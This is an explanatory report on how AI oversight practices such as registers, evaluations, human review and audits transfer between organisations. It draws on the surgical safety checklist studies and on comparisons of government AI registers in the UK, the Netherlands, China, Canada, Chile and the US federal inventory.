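# Which AI oversight practices transfer between organisations and which depend on local conditions

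## What it means for an oversight practice to transfer

AI oversight is the work of keeping track of the AI systems an organisation uses, checking that they perform well enough and dealing with their failures. Hospitals, welfare agencies, banks and employers rely on much the same practices and often borrow the details from one another. For example, a ministry adopts another country's registration form, or a hospital adopts another hospital's testing procedure. Some parts of a borrowed practice work as they did before, but the new organisation has to rebuild other parts around its own people and data.

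Five practices make up most of this work:

- An AI register, or inventory, is a structured list, often public, of the AI systems that a government or organisation uses. A city might list the chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, with its purpose and its supplier. The set of fields on the form is the register's schema.
- An evaluation is a test of how well a system does its task. A hospital might run a tool for reading chest X-rays on a thousand old scans whose diagnoses it already knows. A test of this sort, on the organisation's own cases, is a local validation.
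- Human review puts a person between a system's output and the decision. A caseworker reads a file that a fraud-detection system has flagged before the agency stops a benefit. The score above which the system raises a flag is its alert threshold, and a caseworker who decides against the flag makes an override.
- Incident reporting is the recording of failures and near misses so that other people can learn from them. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a note that transcription software wrote fills in a form, and somebody collects the forms.
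- An audit is an examination of a system, or of the way an organisation manages it, against a stated standard. An outside firm might compare how often a hiring tool passes men and women on to interview.

AI assurance is the general name for activities that produce evidence on whether an AI system is fit for a given use. Two bodies usually share this work: the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a firm that sells triage software is a provider, and a clinic that uses it on patients is a deployer. The deployment context is everything around the system at the deployer's end, including the organisation, its population, data, staff and workflow, and the law it works under. One product may have hundreds of deployment contexts, and even its measured accuracy can vary between them.

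### Form, operation and effect

Suppose a welfare agency requires a caseworker to read the file behind every fraud flag before a payment stops, and the agency wrongly stops fewer payments as a result. A second agency copies the rule into its manual. The practice has now transferred in form, meaning that both agencies have the same rule, template or procedure. If the second agency's caseworkers read the files before payments stop, the practice has transferred in operation. If the second agency also wrongly stops fewer payments as a result, the practice has transferred in effect.

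A practice can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The manual may contain the rule while caseworkers with two hundred flags a day click "confirm" without opening anything. Or they may read every file conscientiously, but the files hold only the records the system used to compute its score, so they have no other information to help them catch a mistake. In that case the agency carries out the practice as its designers intended, but the reviews only delay decisions.

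Each kind of transfer requires different evidence. A copy of the manual is enough to establish transfer in form. To establish transfer in operation, somebody has to watch the work or sample the records. To establish transfer in effect, somebody has to measure the outcome and have some reason to believe it would have been worse without the practice. Governments copy one another's rules for many reasons, not all related to results, so the spread of a rule is evidence only of transfer in form.

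### Core parts, local parts and supporting conditions

Health care researchers faced this problem long before people working on AI oversight did. Implementation science, the study of how proven methods get into routine use, developed after researchers saw that treatments and procedures that did well in trials often did little in ordinary clinics. *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice* (Damschroder, Aron and colleagues, 2009) merged the field's many theories into one list of factors that help or hinder implementation, called the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research. The list covers the method itself, the organisation, conditions outside the organisation, the individuals involved and the process of putting the method in place.

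The framework's most important distinction for transfer is between a method's "core components", which it cannot do without, and its "adaptable periphery", which each site can change without damaging the method. Damschroder and colleagues give the example of a computer reminder to screen patients for obesity. An alert that appears at the right time for the right patient is core. Each clinic can choose whether the alert appears during the nurse's assessment or later, during the doctor's, to suit how the clinic works. In AI oversight, the corresponding terms are core parts, which must stay the same for a practice to work, and local parts, which each organisation must fit to its own setting.

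*The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) still treats recording which components are core and which are adaptable as part of describing any method. It also keeps a separate entry for compatibility, the degree to which a method fits existing workflows, systems and processes. But the framework is a list of factors, and its designers said from the start that it does not specify how the factors interact. Identifying the core parts of a particular audit or review procedure requires an account of how the procedure produces its result, which the framework does not provide.

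The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) sets two conditions under which a policy's result in one place counts as evidence for a result in another. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and the second place must have the full set of support factors that the policy needs. Hardie (2012), Cartwright's co-author on a guide to evidence-based policy, gave surveillance cameras as an example. Cameras need enough police nearby if they work by making arrest likely, whereas cameras that work by deterrence may not need footage that would stand up in court. A town therefore has to check different things before buying cameras, depending on how it expects them to work.

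*Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) turns the idea into a procedure. The planner draws the chain of steps from policy to outcome and identifies what each step needs in order to happen (support factors), what could stop it (derailers) or weaken it (detractors), and what could protect it (safeguards). One of the paper's examples is an oversight practice. A child-protection service replaced an audit in which a manager read case files with one in which the manager and the practitioner discussed a case. The service hoped that managers' praise and criticism would persuade practitioners to adopt a new way of working. For that step to succeed, practitioners had to find the new audits more thorough and draw the right lessons from them. Shortage of time was the detractor, and managers who made time for the audits were the safeguard. A second service could easily copy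 the audit form, but its managers might not have time for the conversations.

### The surgical safety checklist

Researchers measured one surgical practice first in a few hospitals with close support and then across a whole province under a mandate. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The operating team goes through the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items concern the patient and the equipment, such as marking the site of the operation or giving antibiotics within the hour before incision. Others concern the team. Everybody gives their name and role, and the surgeon goes over the critical steps, the likely length of the operation and the expected blood loss.

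Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried the checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before it was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, all aged 16 or over and having surgery other than heart surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The share of patients with major complications, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0% overall, from 10.3% to 7.1% at the four hospitals in high-income countries, and from 11.7% to 6.8% at the four in poorer countries. The death rate fell in both groups, though the fall at the hospitals in high-income countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been chance.

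Besides the list, each of these hospitals had a local investigator in charge, the backing of its administration and a full-time data collector. The central team sent a training video, held a teleconference with every site and visited all of them. Local staff translated the list where necessary and adjusted it to fit their workflow. Three hospitals had to change where patients received their antibiotics.

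From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the mandate as a natural experiment. It compared 109,341 procedures before the checklist with 106,370 after it at 101 hospitals. For each hospital, the first three-month period ended three months before the hospital introduced the checklist, and the second began three months after. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and that of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths, while six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

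The surgical checklist seemed to halve deaths in eight hospitals but did little in a hundred Ontario hospitals. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, thought that the operating teams had probably not used it. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he wrote that "gaming is universal" and that staff who have to document a compulsory checklist will make sure every box is ticked. Ontario's hospitals reported compliance of 98% or more after June 2010, but those figures came from their own staff. Atul Gawande, whose research group helped to develop the checklist, suspected the same in *When checklists work and when they don’t*. He pointed to Britain, where hospitals almost universally reported adoption but observers saw teams follow the critical elements in just 9% of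 cases. If the same was true in Ontario, hospitals there adopted the checklist formally but the practice did not transfer, and the study cannot show whether the checklist saves lives when teams use it.

Gawande went further and overstated the case by describing the Ontario programme as one without team training or local adaptation. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special intervention or educational programme, and nine had written their own version of the checklist. However, the province did not require formal team training or standardise how hospitals introduced the checklist.

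Gawande also thought the study too small and too early to detect a benefit, since about a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which rarely leads to death. He is partly right. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, which excludes anything near a halving but is consistent with the 18% fall in deaths that Gawande cites from 74 US veterans' hospitals, where the checklist came with a day of team training. The Ontario study is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the one reported in 2009, but much weaker evidence against any benefit at all. As for timing, Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

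In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) thought the earlier evidence was the more likely problem. They replied to critics that before-and-after studies are notorious for overestimating benefits, and that the effect reported in 2009 was larger than the combined effect of everything on the checklist. People may also do better because they know they are being studied, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues checked for this and found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the fall in complications, but this was only a partial check because all eight hospitals knew they were in a study.

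Ontario may also have had less to gain. According to the reply to critics, site marking, identity checks and oxygen monitoring had long been standard in North American hospitals. In Cartwright's terms, a reminder works only where people would otherwise forget something. Yet complications also fell at the high-income hospitals in the 2009 study, one of them in Toronto, so this can hardly be the full explanation. The gap between Ontario's complication rate and the 11.0% in the 2009 study doesn't settle the matter either, because Ontario's figures came from administrative records and most of the patients were day patients.

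The dispute stems from uncertainty about which part of the checklist is core. In the 2009 study, results from individual hospitals support different answers. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The items on the list may well have caused this improvement, but one supporting condition was already in place, since the hospital had the antibiotics and had been giving them inconsistently. At one of the richer hospitals, staff already performed all six of the safety steps tracked in the study for 94% of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team conversation may have made the difference, or the fall may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

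Leape firmly saw the conversation as the core of the checklist. In the interview *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), published by the US health-quality agency AHRQ, he described the checklist as a tool for building a team in which everyone feels personally responsible for safety. If he is right, a hospital that ticks all 19 boxes in silence has lost the core of the practice and kept only the parts that can vary between hospitals.

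Later studies have narrowed the disagreement without ending it. According to the review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a randomised trial of 700 patients in India found fewer deaths with the checklist but no change in the total complication rate. A larger trial in two Norwegian hospitals found fewer complications and no demonstrable change in deaths. The analysis excluded the quarter of operations in which teams had not complied. This probably overstates the checklist's benefit, since teams tend to skip it in emergencies. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in Scotland, where every hospital had a local champion and support over several years. Patients who had no operation showed no such trend. But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, and nobody can say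 how much of the fall it caused. *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of the meta-analyses on the subject, found that they agree on lower death and complication rates but that confidence in them should be critically low.

Hospitals in South Carolina could join a voluntary checklist programme with coaching and team training, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at those that completed it. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate, David Urbach and Justin Dimick observed that the state as a whole showed no effect and that hospitals which finish such a programme differ from the rest in many ways. Alex Haynes and Gawande wrote that they "do not disagree" with the criticism that such studies simply pick out hospitals already capable of improving, and that the checklist's effect cannot be separated from the training around it. They argued that even motivated teams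 need tools, and that the checklist is among the best available.

### Common standards and local design

Two general views of oversight run through arguments like this one, and both have a serious case.

Supporters of common standards argue that they make comparison easier and lower costs. If every agency fills in the same register form, a legislator can count systems across agencies and a journalist can see which agency left a field blank. A provider with three hundred customers can answer one set of questions instead of three hundred. A small town with no data scientist can adopt a test it could not have designed. The checklist gives this side some support, since it was meant to work anywhere and all eight of the first hospitals had it running within a month at little expense. Supporters also argue that an organisation free to redesign a practice can remove the part that would have embarrassed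 it. Robert Wachter, who interviewed Leape for the agency, asked him, as an administrator might, why every hospital should have to rework the checklist if it works.

Supporters of local design reply that oversight has to fit into people's daily work. A reviewer needs to see a case while the decision can still be changed, and only people who know the workflow can say when that is. If a reporting form ignores how a ward is run, staff will enter whatever is quickest to type. On this view, a uniform requirement tends to standardise the paperwork, which then hides the fact that practice has not changed. Staff also have more reason to carry out a procedure they helped to shape.

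Some of the best-known successes combine strict, uniform requirements with support for the organisations adopting them. Leape's interview with AHRQ describes the Keystone Project, in which Michigan hospitals set out to eliminate infections from central lines, the catheters that run into large veins. To join, every hospital had to provide a signed commitment from its chief executive, form a team with a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader, and submit data for analysis. The hospitals then spent five months on training and preparation before they began. That kind of support is expensive, which is a large part of the case for simply issuing a standard. Leape imagined asking a state legislature for $10 million to introduce the surgical checklist alone, and expected the legislators to think he was crazy.

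## What government AI registers have in common across countries

A register is probably the easiest oversight practice to copy, since a government can start one with a form and a web page. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, cite a count of 69 active registers worldwide by 2024. Mandatory national registers are much rarer. In an OECD survey of 36 countries, 35 used AI in government, but only three had a register that agencies had to report to, and ten more had one where reporting was optional, as Das and Guha (2026) note in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*.

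### How a register is built

Every register needs a rule about who reports to it. In the UK, public bodies describe their systems on a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The scheme was voluntary at first, and fewer than ten tools were on it in 2022. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By May 2025 it had 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The Dutch national register, which opened in December 2022, is voluntary. As Peljto and colleagues report, the researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen found in 2024 that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

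Which systems a register includes depends partly on how it defines AI. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act give linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods, as examples of systems that are not AI. A register that followed the guidelines could omit a formula that scores thousands of benefit claims. The UK template covers any "algorithmic tool", and about a tenth of UK records describe systems that apply fixed rules. Registers also differ on when a system should be listed. A proposed German register would include only systems that are or have been in use, while a standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, covers systems at seven stages, from planned to retired.

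General-purpose chatbots make it harder to define an entry. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa suggests in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that an official who occasionally translates an email with AI may not need to register that use, but that a tribunal which routinely summarises evidence with AI should. Shared software also complicates entries, because a register could count it as one system or several. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that several Canadian departments had adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the telecommunications regulator.

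Register forms vary greatly in length. Canada's form records each system's identifier, name, department, purpose, main users, developer, supplier and status. It also covers the system's capabilities and data sources, any use of personal data, whether users know they are dealing with AI, and the results the department expects. The UK template is much longer. Arriagada and Garrido (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, counted 37 variables in the earliest UK records and up to 72 in the latest.

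Accounts of the UK register differ on whether anyone checks the answers. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, describe the records as self-declared, with no outside verification and no penalty for a missing record. Arriagada and Garrido, who interviewed people involved in the scheme, report that a central team checks the quality of each record before publishing it. Both accounts can be true if the team checks that the answers are clear and complete but does not verify the facts the department supplies.

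The UK publishes almost everything that departments submit. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows them to hold back information that could endanger health and safety, hamper law enforcement, damage commercial interests or help people to game a process. Departments must also update a record after a substantive change, but they decide what counts as substantive. In 2022 two English police forces published a record for a tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 the record still lacked the assessment and did not mention that the police had put the tool on hold. Pi and colleagues learned of the pause from a report by Amnesty International.

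### The fields that registers share

Das and Guha made the widest comparison of registers so far. In June and July 2026 they searched for public lists of AI systems that covered a whole country or several countries, and excluded lists from single cities or agencies. They collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The number of distinct systems is smaller, because one system can appear in several lists.

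No two registers used quite the same form, so Das and Guha matched fields by concept rather than wording. For example, they treated "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision", each from a different form, as a single field on human involvement. They identified 23 fields this way and recorded which ones each register had. This method makes comparison possible but hides some real differences. An agency could truthfully report that a human takes part in a decision even if its rules do not require anyone to review the system's output.

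Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it. Most also gave the type of technology (15 registers), a description (14) and the stage of development or use (14). Fields that would help someone to challenge a system were rare:

- Only the US inventory had a field for appeals.
- The Dutch and US registers had one for risks.
- The French and Dutch registers had one for the legal basis.
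- The French and US registers had one for external evaluation.

These counts are probably a little low. Arriagada and Garrido describe a section of the UK template on risks, mitigation and impact assessment, yet Das and Guha do not list the UK among the registers that cover risks. The study also excluded city registers, and the Eurocities standard includes a field for how people can object to a decision. Few national registers include such fields, although these examples show that governments can add them.

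Das and Guha compared registers' forms using Jaccard similarity, the number of fields that both forms have divided by the number that at least one of them has. For example, if one form has fields for a system's name, owner, description and supplier, and another has fields for its name, owner, description, status and legal basis, they share three of the six distinct fields, so their similarity is 0.5. The scale runs from 0 for forms with no fields in common to 1 for identical forms. Across 120 pairs of registers, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.53. Chile and Colombia had the most similar forms. Neighbouring countries did not form clear groups, and registers that began within two years of each other were not significantly more alike.

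The paper refers to 17 registers and repositories, but its 120 pairs correspond to 16, since 17 would make 136. The difference seems to come from a merger of two collections. Das and Guha found 17 national sources and dropped those of Australia, China and India, whose data they could not obtain in bulk. They added three multi-country collections to the remaining 14: the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch and lists from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development. This brought the total back to 17. They then merged the two lists, which came from the same source, leaving 16.

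Much of the variation in scores may simply reflect differences in the registers' length, so a low score does not necessarily mean that two governments disagree about what matters. Argentina's register has five of the 23 fields and the US inventory has 21, so the pair could not score above 5/21, or 0.24, even if the US inventory included all five of Argentina's fields.

### Blank answers and missing systems

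The US inventory had the most fields, 21, and the lowest completion rate. Agencies filled in an average of 54.9% of the fields, whereas the registers of Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore were complete. But completion rates can make short registers look more informative than they are. Argentina's had only five fields and Singapore's eight, so the average US record, with about eleven or twelve fields filled in, still contains more than twice as many answers as a complete Argentine one.

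The US inventory has the only field for appeals in the study, and it was among the fields that agencies often left blank. Das and Guha distinguish structural omission, where a register has no field for something, from reporting omission, where the field exists but the agency leaves it empty. Redesigning the form can fix a structural omission, but a reporting omission needs someone with the authority and time to follow up on the missing answer.

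Registers can also miss whole systems. Das and Guha compared some national registers with a multi-country collection covering the same country. They used names, organisations, dates, web addresses and descriptions to find 490 possible matches, then checked each by hand and confirmed 81. The table shows the four comparisons with Public Sector Tech Watch.

| Country | Records in national register | Records in Tech Watch | Confirmed in both | Jaccard overlap |
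|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 0.245 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 0.093 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 0.023 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 0.005 |

In Norway, nearly three-quarters of the Tech Watch records also appeared in the national register, compared with only about one in twenty in the Netherlands. These figures are minimums, since two lists may describe the same system under different names, in different languages or at different levels of detail. Even so, the Dutch figure would come close to Norway's only if a great many matches had been missed.

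The lists differ partly because they have different sources. Tech Watch staff gather cases from press releases and official websites, and public bodies can also submit their own. About 41% of the Tech Watch records are pilots, while 91% of those in the Dutch register are systems in operation. Pilots are more likely to get a press release than old systems that do routine work such as sorting tax forms. Neither list is complete, so the length of a register is not a reliable way to rank governments' use of AI.

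### What different registers are for

The UK and Dutch registers are both meant for public disclosure. The Dutch standard officially aims to let citizens monitor and question the government, and the British one aims to build public understanding and trust. A British department can still use a tool if it has not published a record for it. However, the government has set itself targets, and by the end of 2025 it had published records for all the in-scope tools it had identified in its departments by March 2025, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments.

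China's system, known as Beian ("filing"), applies to companies. In practice, any firm that offers an AI service to the public must complete a filing before launching it. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has separate self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm. For example, firms must address manipulation and users' autonomy for recommendation systems, and misinformation and national security for chatbots. Providers of large models also submit test sets and lists of blocked keywords, and deal with the regulator's local offices in person. Firms have ten working days to report a change.

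The public sees very little of what companies file. The regulator publishes the names of the algorithm, the company and the product, along with the category, main purpose and filing number, in batches of Word documents that cannot be searched together. By November 2025 the documents listed 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the technical material they receive, and could not observe how officials check it. China's power to block a launch is what Cartwright calls a support factor. If another government copied the forms without that power, companies would have much less reason to fill them in.

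Germany has no compulsory federal register. Its nearest equivalent is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), where public bodies voluntarily describe their systems. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it had 115 in use and another 205 in planning, being phased out or at other stages. Peljto and colleagues turned a detailed 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists, then tested the marketplace and a platform for research and industry projects against them. The marketplace did fairly well on basic descriptions. It had fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers examined, with no explanation.

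The researchers concluded that the marketplace mainly helps officials exchange ideas and reuse one another's software. That reading is fair, but it softens the criticism slightly, because a platform for sharing software can succeed without the risk information a watchdog would want. The checklists are also crude, as the researchers point out, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

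The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) says the register will show Canadians where the government uses AI, and also presents it as part of a drive for productivity and value for money. The first version, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 institutions. Staff compiled it from several existing sources as a rough draft for consultation. About 86% of the systems are intended for government employees. The list may be quite useful to an official looking for a translation tool to borrow, but someone refused a visa needs to know how officers used an AI system's output.

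GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, built Chile's register from outside government. It started in 2021 by searching press releases, official websites, tenders and social media. A volunteer committee decides what to include, and each entry needs at least one source from the institution that uses the system. A joint project with Chile's Transparency Council used formal information requests to identify 90 public-sector systems, only 11 of which had any publicly available information.

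By 2024 the Chilean register had 101 systems and the UK's had nine. But the Chilean register's website had only 17 fields, because public sources seldom contain more, GobLab's researchers told Arriagada and Garrido. Student assistants who stay for three to six months do much of the work, and the team has had to correct inconsistent labels. A university can compile a register from public sources in this way without government cooperation, provided that officials publish enough about their systems.

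### Missing context and the case for a common core

The most serious criticism of registers is that they describe software when the public needs to know about decisions. Das and colleagues read all 409 Canadian entries for information about the algorithm, the bureaucratic procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. The entries gave plenty of detail about technical capabilities and time saved, but rarely explained how staff learn to use a system, what happens when its output is wrong, or how much freedom an officer has to disregard it.

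Canada's border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the country's register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, which they might treat as hints or as instructions to search someone's luggage. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the register under that name, although it has been controversial for years. Das and colleagues argue that the result is "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but have no better means of challenging it.

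The study shows what is missing from the register entries, but it did not include observation of staff at work, and the border agency may train its officers well. The draft form also had no fields where departments could report training or human review. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises information on how models were trained, quality assurance, accountability and bias, with a second version of the register due by the end of 2026. The promised topics do not include staff training or appeals.

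Better fields would not help with systems that governments leave out of a register. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen objected early on that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontentious uses and omitted welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They called the likely result "ethics theater". Their criticism of those registers is fair, but it need not apply to all registers. According to Scassa, the Dutch national register has 13 entries on policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing.

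In Nieuwenhuizen's Dutch research, oversight bodies and campaigners said the published information was of limited use to them, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. However, filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. A register may therefore improve an agency's conduct even if few outsiders read it, as long as the people completing the form know the system and take the questions seriously, rather than copying answers from a supplier's brochure.

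Because registers vary, Das and Guha propose a small common core with additional modules, and reject a single universal template. Every register would record a few basic facts, such as an identifier for the system, the responsible organisation, the system's stage of development or use, and the date of the last update. Separate modules would cover procurement, data, human involvement, risk, evaluation and ways to contest a decision. Registers would also define their categories publicly, keep links to their sources, document changes to the form, and distinguish questions that were never asked from those left unanswered.

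The core fields are the stronger half of the proposal. If the Dutch register and Tech Watch used the same identifiers, researchers could tell whether two records concerned the same system without comparing descriptions by hand. An update date would help readers spot outdated records like the one for the English police tool. Oddly, the examples of core fields do not include a description of what the system does, though 14 of the 16 registers already have one and most citizens would look for it first.

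The modules are riskier because, if agencies can choose among them, they will be tempted to skip the ones on risk and appeals, which are the fields that already tend to be absent or blank. It would be safer to tie each module to a kind of use, so that agencies must answer the questions on appeals for any system involved in deciding benefit claims. China's seven templates show that a regulator can vary its questions by type of system, though China also has the power to insist on answers. Some of the detail could stay outside the register. Scassa wants Canadian entries to link to the impact assessments that federal rules already require for automated decisions. Peljto and colleagues suggest attaching model cards, short technical documents on how a model performs and where it fails. Das and Guha have not tried their design on a working register, so it is unclear whether agencies would complete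 the modules more faithfully than the long forms they have now.

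## How agencies answer the same register questions differently

The US federal inventory covers more topics than any other national register in Das and Guha's comparison, and dozens of agencies fill it in from the same instructions. That makes it a good test of how much the answers depend on the agency. Agencies differ a great deal, starting with which systems they list.

### The duty to report and the count of systems

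In December 2020, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, sets the questions. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies had to submit their answers by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. Each entry describes a "use case", a specific situation in which an agency uses AI, so one product can appear many times. Agencies must list planned, pilot, deployed and newly retired uses, and should include a use when in doubt. They can withhold details that the law protects, but they can't withhold details to avoid embarrassment.

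The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part in the register. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research, and the limits of the research exemption have never been clear. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. The agency had begun to include research and development work it had not reported before, and a spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* said the increase did not reflect a major change in NASA's actual use.

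OMB's combined files held 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Press reports of the latest increase disagree because they start from different figures for 2024. FedScoop reported a rise of nearly 70% from 2,133, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reported a rise of 105% from 1,757. The 1,757 figure may be an early tally from before every agency had reported. Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA's new entries account for more than a quarter of the rise from 2,133, and without NASA the increase would have been about 51%.

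Earlier counts were no steadier. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Only five gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development, and two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI. The 20 agencies reported about 1,200 uses, and NASA was one of the two that reported the most. A year later, the government-wide file had only 710 entries. Agencies are unlikely to have dropped hundreds of systems and then brought them back, so much of the difference between counts probably comes from changes in what they thought they had to report.

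Some agencies reported nothing. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026), and its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses.

### The high-impact label

For most uses an agency answers only basic questions, such as what the system does, who built it and what data it draws on. It must answer nine further questions about risk only for uses that it has fully deployed and has itself classified as high-impact. These cover testing before deployment, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, possible harms, fail-safes, appeals and consultation.

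A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to a job, housing or public services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including biometric identification and screening job applicants. An agency can overturn the presumption in writing if the use doesn't meet the definition. It then puts the use in a middle category, "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", and must include a justification in the entry. For uses it simply classifies as not high-impact, an agency doesn't have to give a justification or answer the questions about risk.

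Labelling a use high-impact also creates work for agencies, which had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. An official who is unsure about a borderline case therefore has a practical reason to decide that it is not high-impact.

Agencies apply the high-impact label at very different rates. Veterans Affairs applied it to 215 of its 367 AI uses in 2025, while NASA has applied it to one of more than 400. This is partly because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while most of NASA's AI is still in research. But people within a single agency can also disagree. The Small Business Administration has been piloting a system to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general considered the pilot high-impact but managers did not, even though the model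 could flag someone's loan as fraudulent. The agency had left the pilot out of its inventory, so the public could not have learned of the disagreement there.

### Following the same systems from year to year

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) follows individual uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 files. The title compares the inventories to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over, because each release replaces the one before.

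The researchers had trouble telling which entries described the same system because the 2024 file had no identifiers and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked one. They first linked entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical names. They scored every pair of the remaining entries from 0 to 1, weighting the title 72%, the description 20% and the bureau 8%. A program then found the best one-to-one pairing, and the first author checked the likely pairs by hand. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" counted as one system. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored almost as high, but the first author rejected the match.

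This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, about 62% of the 2024 entries, and 150 uses that appeared in all three years. Agencies may have renamed, merged or dropped the other entries, so the results may not hold for the whole inventory. The form also changed, from 10 fields in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. To allow for this, Das and colleagues compared responses only where the rules required an answer in both years.

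In 2025, OMB merged the 2024 labels for the riskiest uses, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into the high-impact category. The table shows how agencies reclassified the matched uses.

| Classification in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed, but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
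| Blank or other (15) | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses in the top category in 2024, 44 (about one in six) were no longer in it in 2025. Some of these changes may have been correct, since the wording of the rules had changed and officials had had another year to consider each system. Thirteen uses also moved up from "neither" to high-impact. Readers often cannot judge a change, because the rules do not require agencies to explain the largest ones, which are moves straight from the top category to "not high-impact". Of the 28 entries that moved this way, 18 gave no reason.

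Where the rules did require a reason, agencies often supplied boilerplate. The Justice Department justified all 32 of its entries in the middle category with the same sentence, which restated the definition. One of these entries, the commercial records-search service LexisNexis Accurint, had been listed as rights-impacting in 2024. The department moved it to the middle category in 2025 but described its outputs in the same words. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer that question. Across the government, 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts.

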